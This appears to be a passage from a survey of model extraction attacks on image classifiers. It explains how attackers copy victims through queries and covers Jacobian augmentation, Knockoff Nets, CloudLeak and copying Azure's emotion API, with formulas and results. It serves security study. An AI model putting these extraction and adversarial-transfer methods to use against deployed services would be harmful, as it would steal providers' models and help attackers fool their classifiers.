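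Even this method has trouble with deeper layers. *Normal Alignment* reports that it typically recovers only the first hidden layer, and that errors in the signs of deeper units can make the running time exponential again. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) adds that some units are almost always on, so the attacker rarely finds the point where they switch. The attack in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) was tested on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 units each. It recovered the weights, up to sign, of the first two layers and 26 units of the third. Recovering the second layer took about 300,000 boundary points and 4.22 hours, while the earlier method had produced no result after a month.

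Theorists have also applied equation solving to attention, the component that language models use to combine information from different words. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the parameters of a single attention head by reversing the same function that logistic regression uses. For H heads working on vectors of length d, the method in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) needs exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. With 8 heads and vectors of length 64, that is 131,057 queries for 33,280 parameters. These are proofs about isolated attention layers with exact arithmetic, so they are far from an attack on a deployed language model.

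Size and numerical precision still put most commercial networks out of reach of these attacks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that existing query-based attacks could not be applied to its victims, larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) had privileged access to the victim's gradients and internal values, but on the largest test network it recovered none of the ReLUs in the deepest hidden layer.

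Some networks cannot feasibly be extracted through queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network with 3k hidden units can output zero everywhere except in a tiny region, and that finding this region takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values a feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and 30 hidden units, that is about 10^24 queries. Trained networks are presumably not this hard to extract, but the proof means that every efficient attack has to assume something about the network it targets.

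### The failure on real images

Juuti and colleagues tested line-search retraining against a convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 98% accuracy. The attacker had the network's architecture, training settings and output probabilities. After 102,400 queries, the extracted model agreed with the victim on only 6.3% of test inputs, even though line-search retraining had the highest agreement on uniformly random inputs of the attacks they compared. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, test agreement was 0.2% after 110,880 queries.

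The scores are so low partly because they are averaged F-scores. On ten equally common digits, random guessing would score about 10%, and a surrogate that gave every image the same label would score 1.8%. The 6.3% result suggests that the surrogate used only a few of the ten labels on real digits. With 43 equally common signs, giving every image the same label would score 0.1%, so the traffic-sign surrogate had learned essentially nothing about real signs.

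The digit surrogate was also of little use for preparing further attacks. When Juuti and colleagues used it to craft images meant to make the victim model predict a chosen wrong digit, 1.1% succeeded, compared with 1.0% for random noise of the same maximum size.

Papernot and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with even simpler queries. Before settling on augmented digits, they tried training surrogates on Gaussian noise, where each pixel value is drawn from a bell curve, and found that the surrogates couldn't learn. They thought this was probably because noise doesn't represent the images the victim was built for. They gave no figures or details of the test, so it is weaker evidence than the replication, but it supports the same conclusion.

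### Why the same kind of query works in one case and fails in the other

The number of queries per parameter doesn't explain the difference by itself:

| Victim | Parameters | Method | Queries per parameter | Test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | 530 | Equation solving | 1 | 100% |
| Face recogniser, also a regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | 412,160 | Equation solving | 0.1 | Probabilities within about 0.001 |
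| Small neural network (Tramèr and colleagues) | 2,225 | Equation solving | 1 | 98.68% |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer (Jagielski and colleagues) | 100,000 | Direct recovery | 12 | 99.98% |
| Convolutional digit classifier (Juuti and colleagues) | 486,011 | Line-search retraining | 0.2 | 6.3% (F-score) |

The face recogniser was nearly as large as the digit classifier, and its attackers used fewer queries per parameter. But it was a regression, which applies the same weights to every input, so the weights an attacker works out from random pixels are the ones the victim model applies to faces.

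A flexible learner has no such link between distant inputs. Suppose an attacker sends the three queries from the start of this section to the two-feature victim, receives only labels, and builds a copy that gives each input the label of the nearest query. The victim labels (0, 0) and (0, 1) negative and (1, 0) positive. The nearest query to (10, 30) is (0, 1), so the copy predicts negative there, although the victim assigns a 98.2% probability to positive. The copy already fits all three answers, so they can't be used to correct this error.

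A neural network is less crude than this, and the surrogate in the digit experiment even had the victim's architecture. In principle, the attacker had enough equations. Each answer contained nine independent probabilities, giving 921,600 numbers for 486,011 parameters, or almost two per parameter. Tramèr and colleagues had the same ratio in their smallest test on the 2,225-parameter network, and reached 98.17% test agreement. But having enough equations doesn't help if training fails to find their solution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights together until the surrogate fits the queries. Many different settings of the weights may fit the queries about equally well, and those settings can give different answers on digits.

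Direct recovery avoids this by isolating one unit at a time and measuring its weights. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that gives some theoretical support for the distinction. It shows that, for deep networks with random weights, learning methods that use only noisy averages over the data need exponentially more examples as depth increases. Gradient descent is usually such a method, but an attack that compares slopes on the two sides of a single point is not. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the proof doesn't show how hard they are to copy.

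The number of queries probably also explains part of the gap. Jagielski and colleagues used about 4.8 million queries on their 400,000-parameter digit network, 47 times as many as Juuti and colleagues used on a victim of similar size. Nobody in these experiments ran both methods on the same network with the same number of queries, so it is unclear how much line-search retraining would improve with millions of them.

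## How do queries built near the decision boundary work?

Line-search retraining found points near a digit classifier's decision boundary but learned almost nothing about digits, because its searches started from random pixels. An attacker with a few real images can push those towards the boundary instead. Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based augmentation is the best-known way to do this.

### How Jacobian-based augmentation works

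After training a first surrogate on the labelled seed set, the attacker makes an altered copy of each image, gets the victim's labels for the copies and trains a new surrogate on the whole set. Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n·2^ρ images after ρ rounds.

Papernot and colleagues give this rule for altering an image x:

x + λ·sgn(J_F(x)[label])

F is the surrogate, and J_F(x), its Jacobian at x, is a table of how quickly the probability of each class rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label that the victim gave x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies the signs by the step size λ. In the digit experiments, λ was 0.1 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Calculating the Jacobian uses no queries to the victim because the surrogate is the attacker's own model.

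Suppose images had only two pixels, a and b, and the surrogate computed the log-odds that an image is a 7 rather than a 1 as 4a − 3b − 0.5. The image (0.6, 0.4) has log-odds of 0.7, or a 67% probability of being a 7, and the victim also labels it 7. The probability of a 7 rises with a and falls with b, so the signs are +1 and −1. The rule as printed gives (0.7, 0.3), which has an 80% probability of being a 7 and is therefore further from the boundary.

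Juuti and colleagues restate the rule using the slopes of the training loss. These slopes have the opposite signs because the loss rises as the probability of the victim's label falls. The new image is (0.5, 0.5), where the surrogate gives each digit a probability of 50%.

The victim's label for an image the surrogate scores (0.5, 0.5) is useful because the surrogate can't predict it. If the label is 7, the same as the original image's, the surrogate's boundary is too close to the original, and the next round of training can move it. If the label is 1, the victim's boundary must cross the line between the two images.

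Juuti and colleagues' version uses the same calculation as the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial examples. Each query is therefore a trial adversarial example built on the current surrogate, and the victim's answer shows whether it transfers. This suits Papernot and colleagues' aim, which was to produce transferable adversarial examples rather than the most accurate surrogate.

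### The test on MetaMind

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to MetaMind, which automatically trained a classifier on them. Training took 36 hours, and the classifier was 94.97% accurate. They could see only the labels the classifier output and knew nothing about its architecture.

They tried one seed set of 150 images from the MNIST test set and another of 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. The second set let them check that the attack didn't depend on having MNIST images.

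With the MNIST seeds, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 24.86% before augmentation to 80.36% after four rounds and 81.20% after six. With the handmade digits, it rose more slowly, from 18.70% to 40.64% after four rounds and 67.00% after six. The paper reports 6,400 training images, or 100 × 2⁶, which fits the handmade set. By the same formula, the 150 MNIST seeds would have grown to 9,600.

The attackers then built adversarial examples on each surrogate, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the examples from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second. The second surrogate was 14 points less accurate, but its examples transferred only about 5.5 points less often. However, the attackers had little control over which errors they caused. As they increased the change, the classifier labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s.

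### Cutting the number of queries

Doubling the set every round soon becomes expensive. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, limited the growth with reservoir sampling, a method for picking a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker augments the whole set for the first σ rounds. In each later round they augment only κ randomly chosen images. The total number of queries falls from n·2^ρ to

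n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, ten rounds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the seeds and the first three rounds use 100 × 8 = 800 queries. The last seven rounds use 400 × 7 = 2,800. The total is 3,600 instead of 102,400.

They also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. After several steps in one direction, many pixels pass the limits of black or white and have to be cut back to the allowed range, so further steps change the image less. Reversing the sign also lets the attacker try both directions along the slope, whichever version of the rule they use.

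Against a neural network, the basic method reached 78.01% test agreement after nine rounds. Reversing the step raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, still above the basic method, but cut the number of queries from 51,200 to 3,200, according to the formula. Against two other victims, the two changes together reduced agreement, from 79.68% to 77.22% for a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) and from 62.75% to 48.62% for a decision tree.

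With both changes, adversarial examples succeeded almost as often after far fewer queries. Against a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, 96.78% of the examples succeeded after 6,400 ordinary queries, and 95.68% succeeded after 2,000 queries with both changes. But Amazon's classifier was an easy target because it was a logistic regression. When Papernot and colleagues also used a logistic regression as the surrogate, 800 ordinary queries were enough for 96.19% of the examples to succeed.

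### Why repeated steps overlap

In the two-pixel example, the first round turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5). The second round applies the rule to both images. If the surrogate's slopes still have the same signs, (0.6, 0.4) gives (0.5, 0.5) again. If the victim labelled (0.5, 0.5) as a 1, the rule pushes that image back towards the 7s, to (0.6, 0.4). In that case, the second round only produces images that are already in the attacker's set.

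If the victim keeps giving the original label and the signs never change, the images keep moving in a straight line, but most of them are still duplicates. Ten rounds turn one seed into 1,024 entries but only 11 different images, because every image lies zero to ten whole steps from the seed. Real surrogates change between rounds, and an image of a digit has 784 signs that can change, so exact duplicates are less common, though the altered images can still end up close together.

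Juuti and colleagues showed the problem on a small network that sorted two-dimensional points into three classes. When they took six steps without retraining the network enough in between, the basic method produced nothing new after the first step. They suspected the same weakness in their digit experiments, where agreement on uniformly random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round, at 6,400 images.

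Juuti and colleagues tried two changes to the gradient method. In the random-target version, the attacker picks a random wrong class for each copy and steps towards it, so copies of one image move in different directions. The researchers made enough copies to quadruple the set each round, and at that rate 100 seeds become 102,400 images in five rounds instead of ten. In the iterative version, the attacker splits each step into smaller ones and recalculates the slopes after each, so some pixels change more than others.

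They also tested a method that does not use the surrogate. It makes a whole digit image brighter or darker, or shifts each colour channel of a traffic-sign photograph by a random amount. The attacker could prepare all these images before sending any queries.

The table shows results with ten seed images per class, hard labels and just over 100,000 queries. A targeted transfer succeeds only if the victim predicts the wrong class the attacker chose.

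| How the attacker altered the images | Digits: test agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Signs: test agreement | Signs: targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Iterative steps | 95.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| Random targets | 96.8% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Random targets, iterative steps | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Brightness or colour shifts | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

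Combining random targets with iterative steps gave the best targeted transfer on traffic signs and nearly the best on digits. But the colour shifts, which don't depend on the decision boundary, gave the highest test agreement on traffic signs by 13 points. Juuti and colleagues think this is because the photographs vary a lot in contrast, and random colour changes brought the attacker's few images closer to the range the victim had seen in training.

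Untargeted transfer, where any wrong answer counts as a success, was between 98% and 100% for every method on traffic signs. These rates don't distinguish between the methods because this victim was so easy to fool. A surrogate trained on five real images per class reached 91%.

### A few more real images against thousands of altered ones

Juuti and colleagues also trained surrogates on real images alone, which shows how much the altered queries add. They chose the learning rate and training length by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the seed images and testing on the rest. The table compares these surrogates with others whose query sets grew from ten images per class to about 100,000 queries.

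| Queries | Digits: test agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Signs: test agreement | Signs: targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real images per class | 82.9% | 6.5% | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| 50 real images per class | 93% | 16–20% | 47% | 25–35% |
| About 100,000, Papernot and colleagues' method | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| About 100,000, random targets and iterative steps | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
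| About 100,000, colour shifts | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

An attacker with 500 real digits got within 5 points of the best test agreement reached with 102,400 queries. On traffic signs, 2,150 real photographs matched the best gradient method, which used 110,880 queries, and only the colour shifts did clearly better. The traffic-sign photographs come in sequences of up to 30 pictures of the same sign, so 50 photographs of a class may show only a few different signs. More varied photographs might have done better.

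The altered queries were much more useful for targeted transfer. With random targets, they gave about twice the transfer rate of 50 real images per class on digits, and more than twice the rate on traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues built the adversarial examples slightly differently in the two sets of runs, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The way the attacker trains the surrogate also affects these comparisons. A surrogate trained on 100 real digits had 40.0% test agreement under Papernot and colleagues' training settings and 82.9% under settings chosen by cross-validation, with no extra queries. Augmentation seems to add 55 points on digits when measured from the weaker starting point, but even the best version adds only 15 when measured from the stronger one.

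Altered queries are also easier to notice. Juuti and colleagues' detector flagged the basic attack on the digit classifier after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered images.

### When agreement and transfer rate diverge

Papernot and colleagues concluded from three surrogates of a traffic-sign classifier that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its adversarial examples transfer. Two of the surrogates started from 1,000 seeds and reached 71.42% accuracy. The third started from 500 seeds and reached 60.12%, but its adversarial examples transferred at rates between 64% and 69%, at least about as well as the others'.

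Three surrogates is a small sample, and another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained nine surrogates with different architectures against one digit classifier. Accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81%, and transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate, calculated from the nine pairs of figures, is about 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that shared the victim's architecture.

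Both results are plausible. When attackers make their queries the same way, a surrogate that learns the task better will usually also be better for building adversarial examples. When they make them differently, the two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did with colour shifts and random targets. This can happen because test agreement depends on getting ordinary images right, and most of those are some distance from the boundary, while adversarial examples depend on where the boundary lies and which way it faces.

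The choice of surrogate architecture can involve a similar trade-off. Juuti and colleagues paired victims and surrogates of five different complexities. Surrogates more complex than the victim nearly always had test agreement at least as good as surrogates with the victim's architecture. But in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, untargeted adversarial examples transferred less well than they did with matching architectures.

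The best step size is less clear. Papernot and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly affected accuracy but cut the transfer rate for moderately altered digits from 22.35% to 10.82%. Juuti and colleagues found that large steps improved transfer on both digits and traffic signs, but increased agreement on digits and reduced it on traffic signs. The two groups used different training settings and ways of altering images, and either could explain the disagreement.

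This method fails to copy some victims' boundaries. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier partly on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a defence called adversarial training. When they attacked it with changes of that size, 93.55% of the adversarial examples fooled the surrogate but only 1.31% fooled the victim. Training with changes of up to 0.15 was a much weaker defence, and 38.54% of the examples fooled the victim.

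### Crossing the boundary and choosing queries

A fixed step may stop short of the boundary or go far past it. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (Li, Yi and Zhang, 2018) replaced it with other ways of making adversarial examples. DeepFool treats the surrogate's boundaries as flat, calculates the distance to the nearest one, and moves the image about that far towards it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the surrogate's answer.

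On MNIST, with 1,600 queries generated from 100 seeds, the surrogate agreed with the victim 86.28% of the time using DeepFool and 78.65% using the fixed-step method. Adversarial examples built on the DeepFool surrogate were also more effective against the victim, whose accuracy on them was 12.42%, compared with 22.53% for the fixed-step surrogate.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the fixed-step method had the highest agreement after 25,600 queries, at 84.12%, compared with 79.71% for DeepFool. But DeepFool's adversarial examples reduced the victim's accuracy more, to 25.79%, compared with 34.13% for those from the fixed-step method.

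The gap in agreement may be mostly noise. Before the first round of augmentation, all the surrogates had been trained on only 100 unaltered images, yet their agreement varied from 46% to 54%. DeepFool's advantage in transfer is more convincing because DeepFool had the best result of the six methods in every round.

Li and colleagues also tried making many candidate images and sending only the most useful ones. They measured how uncertain the surrogate was about each candidate and how far the candidate was from images already in the set. Distance matters because the most uncertain images may all come from one small stretch of the boundary. On MNIST, reducing the victim's accuracy on adversarial examples to 10% took more than 10,000 queries with the original method, over 1,600 with selection by uncertainty alone, and 600 with both criteria.

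They report an even larger reduction in queries on CIFAR-10, from more than 25,600 to 400. This is surprising given their other results. With 400 queries and no selection, the victim's accuracy on adversarial examples was between 37% and 51%, depending on the method.

### CloudLeak

The victims in these experiments were mostly small networks, or classifiers of small images. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked larger image classifiers on platforms run by Microsoft, IBM, Google, Face++ and Clarifai. On the first three platforms, they created the victims themselves by uploading images of traffic signs, flowers and faces. On the other two, they attacked existing commercial products. Face++'s classifier rated faces for seven emotions, and Clarifai's flagged offensive images.

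The attackers built their surrogates from networks such as VGG19 and ResNet50, which other researchers had already trained on large image collections, and retrained only the last few layers on the victim's answers. For queries, they took images of the kind the victim handled, altered them to fool the current surrogate, and favoured those on which a classifier would be least confident. They then retrained the surrogate and repeated the process with new images.

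One of their ways of altering images, called FeatureFool, works on a network's internal features, the numbers that its hidden layers compute from an image. The attacker takes a source image x and a guide image g from another class, then searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

d(x′, x) + c·max(D(x′, g) − D(x′, x) + M, 0)

Here d measures the visible change, D measures the difference between two images' internal features, and c sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is zero once the altered image's features are closer to the guide's than to the source's by at least the margin M. The altered image might look like one traffic sign to a person but resemble another in the network's features.

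Yu and colleagues report high accuracy with about 3,000 queries against networks of about 200 million parameters. They compare this with an earlier attack that sent images without selecting them and used about 66,000 queries on networks of similar size. The comparison is loose because the attacks targeted different models and the platforms keep the models' architectures secret.

Some of the figures are also unreliable. The comparison lists Juuti and colleagues' networks at about 100 million parameters, but *CloudLeak DNN Model Extractions From Commercial MLaaS Platform*, the slides for a talk on the same attack at the Black Hat security conference, lists them at about 10 million. The largest network whose size Juuti and colleagues report had 1.09 million.

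Yu and colleagues justify querying near the decision boundary by analogy to linear classifiers, which an attacker can copy using far fewer boundary points than random points.

In the earlier attacks on linear classifiers, the attacker searched for each boundary point with repeated queries to the victim. The altered images instead lie near the *surrogate's* boundary, which may be far from the victim's in the early rounds. The attacker can't tell from a hard label how far an image is from the victim's boundary, but a confidence score gives some indication, and all five platforms returned one.

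### Does the gain come from the boundary or from the real images?

We can't answer this from most experiments with these queries, because the attacker has both advantages at once. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers. Six of them used adversarial changes to make queries, and in five of those the attacker started with images from the victim's own dataset or the same problem domain.

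Juuti and colleagues' experiments come closest to separating the effect of querying near the boundary from the effect of using real images. On digits, line-search retraining, which used the boundary but no real images, reached only 6.3% test agreement and 1.1% targeted transfer. Brightness shifts, which used real images but not the boundary, reached 88.9% agreement and 6.4% transfer. Random targets with iterative steps used both and reached 96.7% agreement and 32.6% transfer.

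On digits, real images accounted for most of the test agreement, and pushing them towards the boundary accounted for most of the targeted transfer. On traffic signs, pushing images towards the boundary again greatly improved transfer, but colour shifts produced better agreement. The comparison is imperfect because a brightness shift changes every pixel in the same direction, while a gradient step brightens some pixels and darkens others. A fairer control would change each pixel by the same amount as a gradient step, but in a random direction.

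Experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues also suggest that the source of the images strongly affects test agreement. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only hard labels. Their surrogates reached 81.3% to 82.7% test agreement with 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.0% to 78.8% with 45,000 generated images. They also compared random selection with active learning, adversarial augmentation, and a combination of the two, and reported that active learning can improve the attack that uses generated images.

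Their results also suggest that CloudLeak's low query count may be explained by starting from a trained network. Against one of the three victims, a surrogate trained from scratch on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 50.4% test agreement, while one already trained on ImageNet reached 81.3%. With 45,000 images, they reached 90.6% and 91.7%. The two surrogates also had different architectures, but the pattern suggests that starting from a trained network greatly reduces the number of queries needed when the query budget is small.

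To control for this, Yu and colleagues retrained the same kind of surrogate on randomly chosen unaltered images. They conclude that the altered images trained it better, so the alterations probably helped. Their comparison with earlier attacks doesn't isolate that contribution, because it combines the effects of altered images and trained networks.

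## Why can unrelated natural images copy an image classifier?

An attacker with no retinal scans can copy much of a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease by sending it photographs of dogs, pizzas and furniture. The attacker doesn't have to alter the photographs, search for a decision boundary or even know what the classifier is for. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of this.

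### Four victims and three pools

Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims. One sorted photographs into 256 kinds of object, one into 200 bird species and one into 67 kinds of indoor scene. The fourth graded retinal scans on a five-point scale. Each victim was a ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers, and was pretrained, meaning it learned to classify ImageNet photographs before training on its new task. All four returned soft labels.

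The attacker in this scenario doesn't know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. The bird classifier, for example, returns a list of 200 numbers without species names. But in the main experiments, the surrogate was also a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, so it had a lot in common with the victim before the first query.

The attacker took queries from three pools. The first contained 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The second contained about 550,000 photographs in 600 categories from OpenImages, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The third contained 2.2 million images and combined the first two pools with the training images of all four victims. It represents an attacker who has all the relevant images but doesn't know which ones they are.

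The ImageNet and OpenImages pools were more closely related to some victims than to others. ImageNet has categories for 108 of the 256 kinds of object, 10 of the 67 indoor scenes, 2 of the 200 bird species and none of the retinal grades. The figure for birds understates the overlap. For example, Orekondy and colleagues didn't count ImageNet's general hummingbird category because the victim distinguished three species of hummingbird. The retinal grader is therefore the clearest test of whether unrelated images can copy a classifier.

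The table shows accuracy on each victim's test images. The attacker sent 60,000 queries in every row except the second, where the queries were the victim's own training images (between 6,000 and 34,100 of them).

| Source and selection of queries | Objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim itself | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Victim's own training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
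| ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| OpenImages, adaptive | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| Combined pool, random | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| Combined pool, adaptive | 82.7% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% |

Surrogates trained on photographs picked at random from ImageNet or OpenImages reached between 81% and 96% of the victims' accuracy. For copying the bird classifier, 60,000 random ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as the classifier's own 6,000 training photographs.

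These ratios overstate how well the retinal surrogate did. Its test set had 200 scans of each grade, so guessing would score 20%. The victim scored 38.1 points above guessing and the ImageNet surrogate scored 27.7 points above it, so the surrogate recovered about 73% of what the victim had learned, not 82%. That is still a large share, given that the attacker sent no retinal scans.

The surrogates could also recognise things that were missing from the pool. The object classifier had a class for the cartoon character Homer Simpson, but ImageNet doesn't. The classifier rated one ImageNet photograph 81% Homer Simpson and 7% refrigerator. After training on such answers, the surrogate identified a picture of Homer Simpson with 99% confidence. It rated another picture of him 42% Superman and 40% Homer Simpson.

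### Choosing photographs by reward

Random selection can waste many queries, for example by sending thousands of dog photographs to a bird classifier. Orekondy and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive policy that learns which categories of photograph to send. The policy needs a category label for each image in the pool, though the attacker could get rough labels by clustering similar images.

The policy arranges the categories in a tree. For ImageNet, the tree has 30 broad groups, with the 1,000 categories below them. At each step, the attacker picks a group at random, then a category within it, and sends four photographs from that category. The policy then calculates a reward r from the answers and changes the score H(z) of each chosen branch z to

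H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

Here r̄ is the average reward over the last 25 steps, π(z) is the current probability of choosing z, and α is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has chosen z. The attacker also adjusts the scores of the branches it didn't choose. The probability of choosing a branch is proportional to e^H.

Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of picking each of ten groups, and picks birds for the first time. If the reward is 0.25 above average, the score for birds rises by 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the chance of picking birds next time rises to about 12%.

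Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards, alone and in combination:

- Certainty is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. A large gap suggests that the photograph resembles the victim's training data.
- Diversity is high when the victim gives some classes more probability than they have received recently. It keeps the attacker from sending pictures of one class only.
- Loss is high when the surrogate's prediction differs from the victim's answer.

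Rewarding certainty reverses the usual rule in active learning, which is to query the examples with the least certain predictions. Rewarding uncertainty instead made the attack less effective, because the victim's predictions were often uncertain for irrelevant photographs. The usual rule works better when every example in the pool is relevant.

The adaptive policy helped most with the combined pool. Against the bird classifier, it needed 10,000 queries to reach the 68.3% accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. The victim's bird photographs made up about 0.3% of that pool, so 60,000 random queries would have included fewer than 200 of them. The policy selected these photographs early, then selected images from related categories, such as ostriches, once it had used them up.

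An attacker normally wouldn't have the victim's training images. With ImageNet or OpenImages alone, the policy beat random selection by 0.3 to 4.5 points on objects, birds and indoor scenes. On retinal scans, it was 3.1 points worse than random selection with ImageNet, 0.6 worse with the combined pool and 0.7 better with OpenImages. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent across all four victims. With only 1,000 test scans, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the retinal results probably show no real difference.

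Orekondy and colleagues think the policy failed on this victim because the victim gave confident answers to every photograph, which made the certainty reward useless. The policy favoured ImageNet categories such as carbonara, manhole covers, pizzas, domes and woks. Many of these are round, like retinal images, but this may be a coincidence, since the policy didn't beat random selection.

### How a lamp post can teach a surrogate about herons

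A bird classifier can only give a wrong answer to a photograph of a lamp post, but that answer can still show how the classifier combines visual features. The early layers of an image network respond to features such as edges, colours and textures, and later layers to larger patterns. The last layer adds up the evidence from these features for each class. Photographs of birds and of street furniture share many of these features.

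Suppose a bird classifier has one feature for bright red patches and another for long, thin vertical shapes. The attacker sends it two photographs:

| Photograph | Red patch | Thin vertical shape | Cardinal | Heron | All other birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Yes | No | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Red lamp post | Yes | Yes | 60% | 30% | 10% |

For the tomato, a cardinal is 22 times as likely as a heron. For the lamp post, it is only twice as likely, so the thin shape has divided the ratio by 11. If the classifier gives the two birds equal probability when both features are absent, an image with a thin shape and no red, such as a photo of a heron standing on its long legs, should make a heron 11 times as likely as a cardinal. The surrogate can therefore learn to tell herons from cardinals without training on images of either bird.

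With hard labels, both answers would have been "cardinal". The attacker would have no evidence that the classifier associates thin shapes with herons until some other photograph, perhaps of a grey lamp post, got the label "heron". A large and varied enough pool will contain such photographs, but the attacker may need many more queries to learn the same thing.

If the surrogate already computes the same features as the victim, the attacker mainly has to find the weights in the last layer. This is a multiclass regression on those features, so it resembles the equation solving that works for logistic regression. A surrogate that starts with random weights has to learn the features as well.

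Real features are far less tidy than this. Orekondy and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, but several of their results fit it. They trained a victim from scratch on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with photographs of other things. After 50,000 queries, a surrogate also trained from scratch reached 46.5% accuracy, while a pretrained one reached 78.9%. Pretraining mattered much less for a simple digit classifier, where surrogates without it recovered 98% of the victim's accuracy, even when the queries were pictures of clothing or Japanese characters.

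The runner-up classes in a soft label also help train a surrogate. On the object classifier, surrogates trained only on the top class had 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on complete soft labels. Training on the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and the top five to 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimals lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

The surrogate doesn't need the same architecture as the victim. ResNet-34 and VGG-16, two pretrained networks with different designs, copied each other about equally well. This also fits the explanation, since networks pretrained on the same photographs could learn similar features even if their layers differ. Larger surrogates generally did better, and AlexNet, an older and simpler network, did worst.

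### Three million photographs and hard labels

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues had already copied classifiers in *Copycat CNN* (2018), using unrelated photographs and only hard labels. They sent every image in a pool of about 3.3 million from ImageNet and 123,000 from Microsoft COCO, so they had no rule for choosing queries and no tight query budget.

They attacked three victim models of their own: one recognised seven facial expressions, one recognised nine kinds of object and one detected pedestrian crossings in satellite images. They also trained surrogates on a smaller set of related images. The last column of the table shows networks that they trained on those related images with the true labels, without using the victim. Accuracy is an average over the classes.

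| Task | Victim | Unrelated photographs | Related images | Both | Related images, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| Objects | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Crossings | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 92.8% |

For every task, training on unrelated photographs with the victim's labels worked better than training on related images with their true labels. The victim's labels also worked better than the true ones on the same related images, by 7.9 points on the object task. Correia-Silva and colleagues suggest that copying a victim's answers, including its mistakes, may be more useful than training on a small set of correctly labelled images.

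However, these tasks were fairly easy for the attacker. The object classes came from CIFAR-10 and included dogs, ships and trucks, which also appear in ImageNet. In the facial expression test, victim and surrogate both started from a network already trained to recognise faces, so the surrogate had useful features for faces before training on any of the victim's labels. None of the victims had more than nine classes, and Correia-Silva and colleagues say that the method still needed testing on problems with hundreds or thousands of classes.

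### Two commercial services

Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, a paid service that recognised facial expressions. The cheapest suitable plan required customers to mark where the face was. Most of the pool images had no face, so the attackers marked each entire image as a face. Labelling 3.42 million images took nearly four days and cost $342.07.

The service was 35.1% accurate on the researchers' test photographs, and the surrogate was 34.1% accurate. The researchers describe this as copying 97.3% of the service's performance, but that figure compares accuracies and doesn't measure how often the two models agree on the test photographs. Another surrogate, trained on 65,660 face images that cost $6.57 to label, reached 35.4%. For this service, a small number of relevant images did at least as well as millions of irrelevant ones, at about a fiftieth of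 the price.

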